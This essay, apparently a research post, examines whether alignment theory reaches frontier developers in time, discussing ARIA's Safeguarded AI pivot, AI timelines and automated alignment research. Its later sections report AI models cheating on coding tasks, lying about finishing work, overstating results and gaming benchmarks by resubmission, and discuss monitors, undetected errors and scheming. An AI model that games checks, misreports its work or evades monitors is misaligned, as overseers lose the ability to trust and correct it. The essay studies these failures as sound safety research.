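ARIA cancelled most of this. ARIA (2025) had offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning part, with applications due on 1 October. That November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, so ordinary models would probably soon acquire the abilities that the grant was meant to develop. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

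ARIA later dropped the second round of physical applications too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had expected that a gatekeeper might be the acceptable way to use dangerous models, but companies released powerful models without one. Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools, and Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The tools will first be used in cybersecurity, where AI could help prove that software has no exploitable flaws.

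This is a sensible place to look for users. In an earlier American military programme, software with proofs of this kind withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Some of the original applications also continue. For example, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their work, and is testing products with companies.

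The programme began as a way to make powerful AI itself safe to use, but its theory of change is now mainly to make society more resilient to AI. ARIA kept funding the theoretical part and gave it more money, but cancelled the parts meant to prove the sceptics wrong about training and physical applications. Some theory grants have ended too. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory as closed, though this may only mean that it reached its planned end. The cancellations support the sceptic who said the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead, at least for the first few years, but they don't show that the mathematics failed.

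Planning for use did help ARIA change course. It had written down what it expected of developers and governments, so it could see that those expectations were wrong and move the money while more than two years of the programme remained. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce a system that somebody relies on.

### When the first user wants a more capable model

In all these cases, people adopt theory readily if it helps them build better AI. This leads to a serious objection to foundational research, that developers will use it to speed up AI long before they use it to make AI safe. µP has already sped up AI, and ARC's estimator can train networks as well as analyse them. ARIA says openly that AI companies can use its tools to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dovetail's example of theory revealing what is possible is *E* = *mc*², which people now mostly associate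 with the atomic bomb.

How much this matters depends on the size of the speed-up. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point. Christiano thinks ARC's work could lower it by about 0.4 points, so the work would do net harm if it also brought dangerous AI forward by more than about five months. One training trick is very unlikely to speed up AI that much, but a complete science of deep learning, which some learning theorists are trying to develop, might.

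Irving argues that safety needs theory more than capabilities research does. Capabilities researchers can make progress by trial and error, because a weak model is easy to notice and fix. People who align a superintelligence may not get a second try. This is a good reason to expect theory to help safety more than capabilities if both sides use it equally, but the record of adoption suggests they won't.

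Dalrymple argues that the two kinds of progress support each other, since models that are better at proofs will make the verification tools more valuable. This argument holds for software, where a checker that accepts only valid proofs is hard to fool. It is weaker for ARC, because faster training doesn't automatically improve estimates of how often a model will cause a catastrophe.

Researchers also say that developers would have found the useful parts of a result anyway. If so, the researchers can't take full credit for its safety benefits, because developers might have achieved those without them too.

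Secrecy could reduce the danger, but it has drawbacks. ARIA planned to publish the theory and keep much of its machine learning research private, inside one organisation with strong security. After the cancellation, mostly the public part remains, and work on the tools is open-source or freely licensed by default. Resolution will also publish quickly and openly by default, after a review for dangerous uses, but it hasn't said what would fail the review. A rule written before there are any results would be more convincing, because researchers who have just proved something exciting are poor judges of whether to hide it. MIRI was much more secretive with its 2017 programme, and gave up outside review as a result.

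A reasonable compromise would be to publish obstacles and negative results immediately, and to delay results that make training substantially cheaper until someone has checked whether they also help safety. This would have delayed µP but not stopped it, because its developers weren't trying to make AI safe.

### What would count as adoption

Citations, grants and joint papers with developers are weak evidence that a result has been adopted, because all of them can happen without any change to a model. A developer's announcement that it uses a theory-based method is stronger evidence, but the developer might have done the same thing without the theory.

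The most persuasive evidence that a theoretical result is being used would be a developer paying for a safety method that doesn't make its model more capable. For debate, this could be a released model trained under a rule against fragile arguments, even though the rule required, say, 20% more computing power. The developer would also publish a comparison with an ordinary critic given the same computing power. If the rule made no difference, developers would have adopted debate but not the later theorems. For singular learning theory, engineers might stop or change a training run because of a warning that their other checks hadn't given. For a safety case, an outside reviewer would have to reject a release because a theorem's assumptions didn't hold, since a reviewer who never rejects anything isn't relying on the theorem.

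The influence of warnings and concepts is harder to trace. An investigator would have to ask the people who made a decision what they had planned before they saw the result, preferably soon afterwards and with documents to check their memories. The investigator should also record every use that made models cheaper or more capable. If that list were long after several years, and there were still no safety uses for which developers had given something up, the objection about capabilities would be largely right. A few well-documented safety uses of that kind would refute the claim that theory can't reach frontier models, but they wouldn't show that it reaches them often.

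## Whether theory can arrive in time, and what automated research changes

Developers can adopt a safety method only if it exists before the systems that need it, and there may be little time left to develop one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

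The forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, changed their minds mainly because of one report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. That is little evidence for such a large change, but when the group extrapolated from Anthropic's own figures on automation and from workers' reports of their productivity, it got late 2027 and mid-2028.

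Other forecasts vary widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Ege Erdil, who is more sceptical, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

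The forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast. Its members had earlier forecast faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

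### How a deadline changes the value of a slow agenda

Suppose one agenda needs two years and has a 5% chance of success if it gets them, while another needs ten years and has a 20% chance if it gets those. A forecaster who thinks there is a 90% chance of having two years and a 60% chance of having ten should put the quick agenda's overall chance of success at 4.5% and the slow one's at 12%. A forecaster who puts the chances of having that much time at 50% and 10% should put the agendas' overall chances at 2.5% and 2%.

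The two forecasters rank the agendas in opposite orders, even though they agree about the research. Under the shorter forecast, the slow agenda is still worth a sixth of what it is worth under the longer one. A funder who doesn't know which forecaster is right has a reason to support both agendas. Mowshowitz similarly argues that any plan is bad if it assumes there is time after 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

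This calculation assumes that research will continue at its present speed, which it may not if AI does much of the work.

### Two reasons to stop, and Christiano's reply

Some people conclude that theory is now too slow. MIRI's leaders and Gillen think agent foundations is unlikely to help if superintelligence comes soon, and the famous theories of the past often took decades to become useful. Yudkowsky went further in an August 2026 debate with Irving, transcribed in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). He said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed.

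Others conclude that human theorists can wait because AI will soon do the work. Christiano describes a plan that Patel summarises as hoping AI systems will solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself. If thousands of AI systems could repeat a decade of theoretical research in a month, a year of human work now would add very little.

Christiano nevertheless wants people to prepare, because he expects the later period to be a bad time to think. If existing methods break down, he expects a slowdown to provide months or years of extra time, and thinks a delay of even four years is less likely than not. He also expects immediate threats to take up much of people's attention. AI will speed up many things, but its conceptual research may still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. Even very capable AI systems may struggle to divide a problem into parts that many copies can solve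 at once, and people may not understand unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to trust them.

Researchers also have to prepare for the right kind of AI. Christiano thinks his published 2016 guess about what transformative AI would look like describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. He is judging his own forecast, but developers do use the methods he described, large neural networks and reinforcement learning. He also doubts that researchers will learn much by waiting to see how current methods fail, because a model that tries to take over a government could simply be a smarter version of one that hacks a website to get reward.

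His argument depends on whether AI speeds up the choice of definitions and questions as well as the proofs and experiments. Suppose a theory needs ten years of human work, six for proofs and experiments and four for choosing definitions and questions. If AI makes the proofs and experiments 20 times faster but doesn't help with the choices, the theory takes 4.3 years, longer than the delay Christiano expects. If people have already done three of the four years of choosing, the rest takes 1.3 years, which might fit within that delay. But if AI also makes the choosing 20 times faster, the whole theory takes six months, and the early start saves less than two months.

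The case for preparing therefore depends on AI remaining much worse at choosing definitions and questions than at proving things, and on people having time to prepare. Christiano's own forecast leaves a substantial chance that they have less than a year.

### Proofs as a filter

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation and thinks theory is well suited to it. AI systems can generate huge numbers of research ideas, but most will be wrong, so researchers need easy ways to tell real progress from apparent progress. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof, which gives the AI a reliable signal to learn from.

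Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good. Experiments let through all the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, so 99 bad ideas survive. If researchers also require a proof, and this independently removes nine-tenths of the remaining bad ideas, about 10 bad ideas remain alongside the 10 good ones. A human reviewer can then spend time on each of the roughly 20 survivors, half of which are good.

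A proof is useful here only if it concerns the right thing. It shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which in alignment theory usually describe a much simplified system. Resolution acknowledges this and plans to test its theorems with experiments. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models can't yet do it as well as the best human researchers. It proposes that experienced people guide many AI researchers, much as universities give successful professors larger laboratories. It does not express confidence that this will work in time.

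Irving sees some hope because people have made little effort so far, so some good definitions may be easy to find. For example, researchers have studied the "personas" of language models (clusters of related character traits) for only a year or two, and nobody has spent a decade looking for the right concepts.

### AI's record on problems people have already stated

AI is already very good at proving theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the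 end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also used a computer to confirm both this proof and a later 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

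Resolution had already pointed to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible. In early December 2026, the LessWrong user djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That pace was about 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI isn't succeeding merely by searching for exceptions.

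All these results concern questions that people had already chosen. For 167 years, mathematicians had known exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish, and a list of much-discussed problems can't include a question nobody has thought to ask. Even the shorter version of the Riemann proof almost certainly contains definitions of its own, so AI can probably invent useful concepts while working towards a goal. But the goal also provides a test of those concepts, because a bad definition doesn't lead to a proof. There is no such test for a definition of "optimiser", so an AI could prove a thousand theorems about one that wrongly counts bottle caps as powerful optimisers.

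Foundational agendas can still gain a great deal from automated research where they have stated precise conjectures. An OpenAI model resolved ARC's conjecture about cumulative squared error, and ARC's matching sampling principle is an obvious next target. Agent foundations has fewer such statements, so it stands to gain less for now.

### A test of invention

Research on machine learning has been harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups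 also overstated their results.

The models failed to find a good idea even though this task, unlike most conceptual research, had a clear score they could use to check whether an idea worked. However, the test covers only one technique, and matching a method that human researchers thought worth publishing is a high bar. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method. They already knew of that method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

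There is other evidence that models lag on less well-defined work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Irving thinks the lag is well short of years, because companies keep collecting data on a wider range of tasks. He also wishes somebody published a curve of how fast models are improving at tasks without checkable answers. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure as those abilities grow.

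### How automated research could be persuasive and wrong

Irving also co-wrote the most detailed argument against relying on automation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is scheming. They argue that even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research, the plan could leave people confident that a dangerous system is safe.

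The argument starts from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can state exactly what makes it one. On others, human judgement errs systematically, and alignment research depends on several of these. Researchers can't give a superintelligence the chance to seize power and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or deliberately flawed models, and decide how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. They then have to combine many such results without knowing how far they share the same mistakes.

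Combining results can lead to a badly wrong conclusion even if every study is competent. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that makes them miss it. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times as high.

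People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research would be worse. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share its blind spots and can write more papers than anyone can read. Eventually their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

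In most sciences, later experiments would expose the errors, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone found them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, and that they can't learn this from ratings by people who judge those tasks badly. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would then need a way to predict how models generalise. They could also use methods like debate, but existing versions can't properly combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

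This gives theorists another reason to work now. If developers need a theory of generalisation before they can trust automated research, they can't safely leave that theory to the automated researchers.

The weakest step is the claim that the errors will go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues have good evidence that models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But these figures cover only cases that people detected. Undetected errors can't be counted this way, so the argument needs experiments in which someone already knows the right answer.

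### Automated researchers on measurable failures

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from a study of easier tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten familiar ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the search could last 48 hours. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. They couldn't copy a stronger model's behaviour, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

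The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models retrained with their top methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents hadn't been told about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on every failure, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. This comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. In a more informative comparison, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't detectably improve their results over 30 runs. That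 counts somewhat against Resolution's plan to have experienced people guide AI researchers, although these tasks had a clear score and Resolution wants human judgement mainly for tasks without one.

People still did most of the conceptual work in advance by deciding which behaviours mattered and building the benchmarks. When the agents could optimise only a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so they needed several good measures of the same failure. The agents also relied heavily on published ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods used variations on one known approach, and removing their literature review reduced the share of the possible improvement they achieved from 29.4% to 20.7%. That last result comes from only one run with the review and one without, but it suggests that work people publish now could make later automation more productive.

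The study doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They chose these tasks partly because benchmarks, rather than opinion, determine whether a method works. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 trials, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced a winning method. This is encouraging, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitors could compare what an agent wrote with what its code did, a check that has no equivalent for a bad definition.

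In a final experiment, which was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to create training data that raised an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model scored 72%. Developers may therefore soon be able to automate much of the work of fixing known problems. That would make human theory more valuable relative to other human work, since theorists mostly study problems that have no benchmark.

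### Judging agendas when proofs are cheap

Bowkis and colleagues mention in a footnote that deciding which research directions deserve resources is another hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. There are certainly no clear criteria for judging a foundational agenda. The evidence that people make systematic errors when judging agendas is more mixed. Reviewers disagree a great deal, but much of that disagreement is noise, which a funder can reduce by consulting more reviewers. Adding reviewers doesn't remove a shared preference for confident applicants or familiar methods.

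An AI adviser trained on funders' approval would probably learn funders' preferences. AI can also help any applicant write a detailed and plausible theory of change, so a well-written one is now weaker evidence that the applicant has thought carefully. Funders can avoid some of these problems by relying on predictions, because it doesn't matter who wrote a prediction if an outsider can check it against a new measurement.

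Theorems are becoming weaker evidence of skill in the same way. The two previous editions of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions. *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the conference's public list, showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must come with a video in which one author explains the paper.

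Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre. If an excellent team has a 60% chance of proving some theorem and a mediocre one has a 10% chance, a proof raises the probability that the team is excellent to 86%. If AI raises those chances to 95% and 80%, a proof raises the probability that the team is excellent to only 54%. Failing to prove the theorem is then more informative than proving it, since failure lowers that probability to 20%.

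A theorem's other use is to settle whether something is true, and a proof that took little effort does this as well as one that took a lot. A funder can now ask a team to list the conjectures its agenda depends on, and have AI systems try to prove or refute them before paying for several years of work. A team that can't state any is hard to help this way, which is itself useful to know. The STOC committee's video rule is also worth copying, with researchers explaining which definition they chose, what they rejected, and what would be different in a real network if they were wrong.

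### What would settle the matter

We will eventually learn which timelines were right, but probably too late for that to help. Irving expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligence. Researchers can more easily test in advance whether AI can choose good definitions.

An outsider could give a vague concept, such as optimisation or deception, to three groups: researchers alone, AI systems alone, and AI systems that start from the researchers' early definitions. Each group would define the concept and use its definition to predict measurements on networks it hadn't seen. The outsider would also keep a secret list of awkward examples like the bottle cap. If the AI systems working alone did as well as the other groups on ten or twenty concepts, people could postpone most theoretical work. If AI systems did well only when they started from the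 researchers' definitions, Christiano would be right that preparation matters. The outsider should repeat the test every few months, because each new model could change the result.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a different experiment to test the worry about undetected errors. One team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of safety research, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Planted errors may be easier to find than those that survive training against human reviewers, so finding most of them would be only moderately reassuring. If the second team missed a large share, developers would have strong evidence against handing over alignment research to AI. They should run the experiment while people still do enough of that research to take it back.
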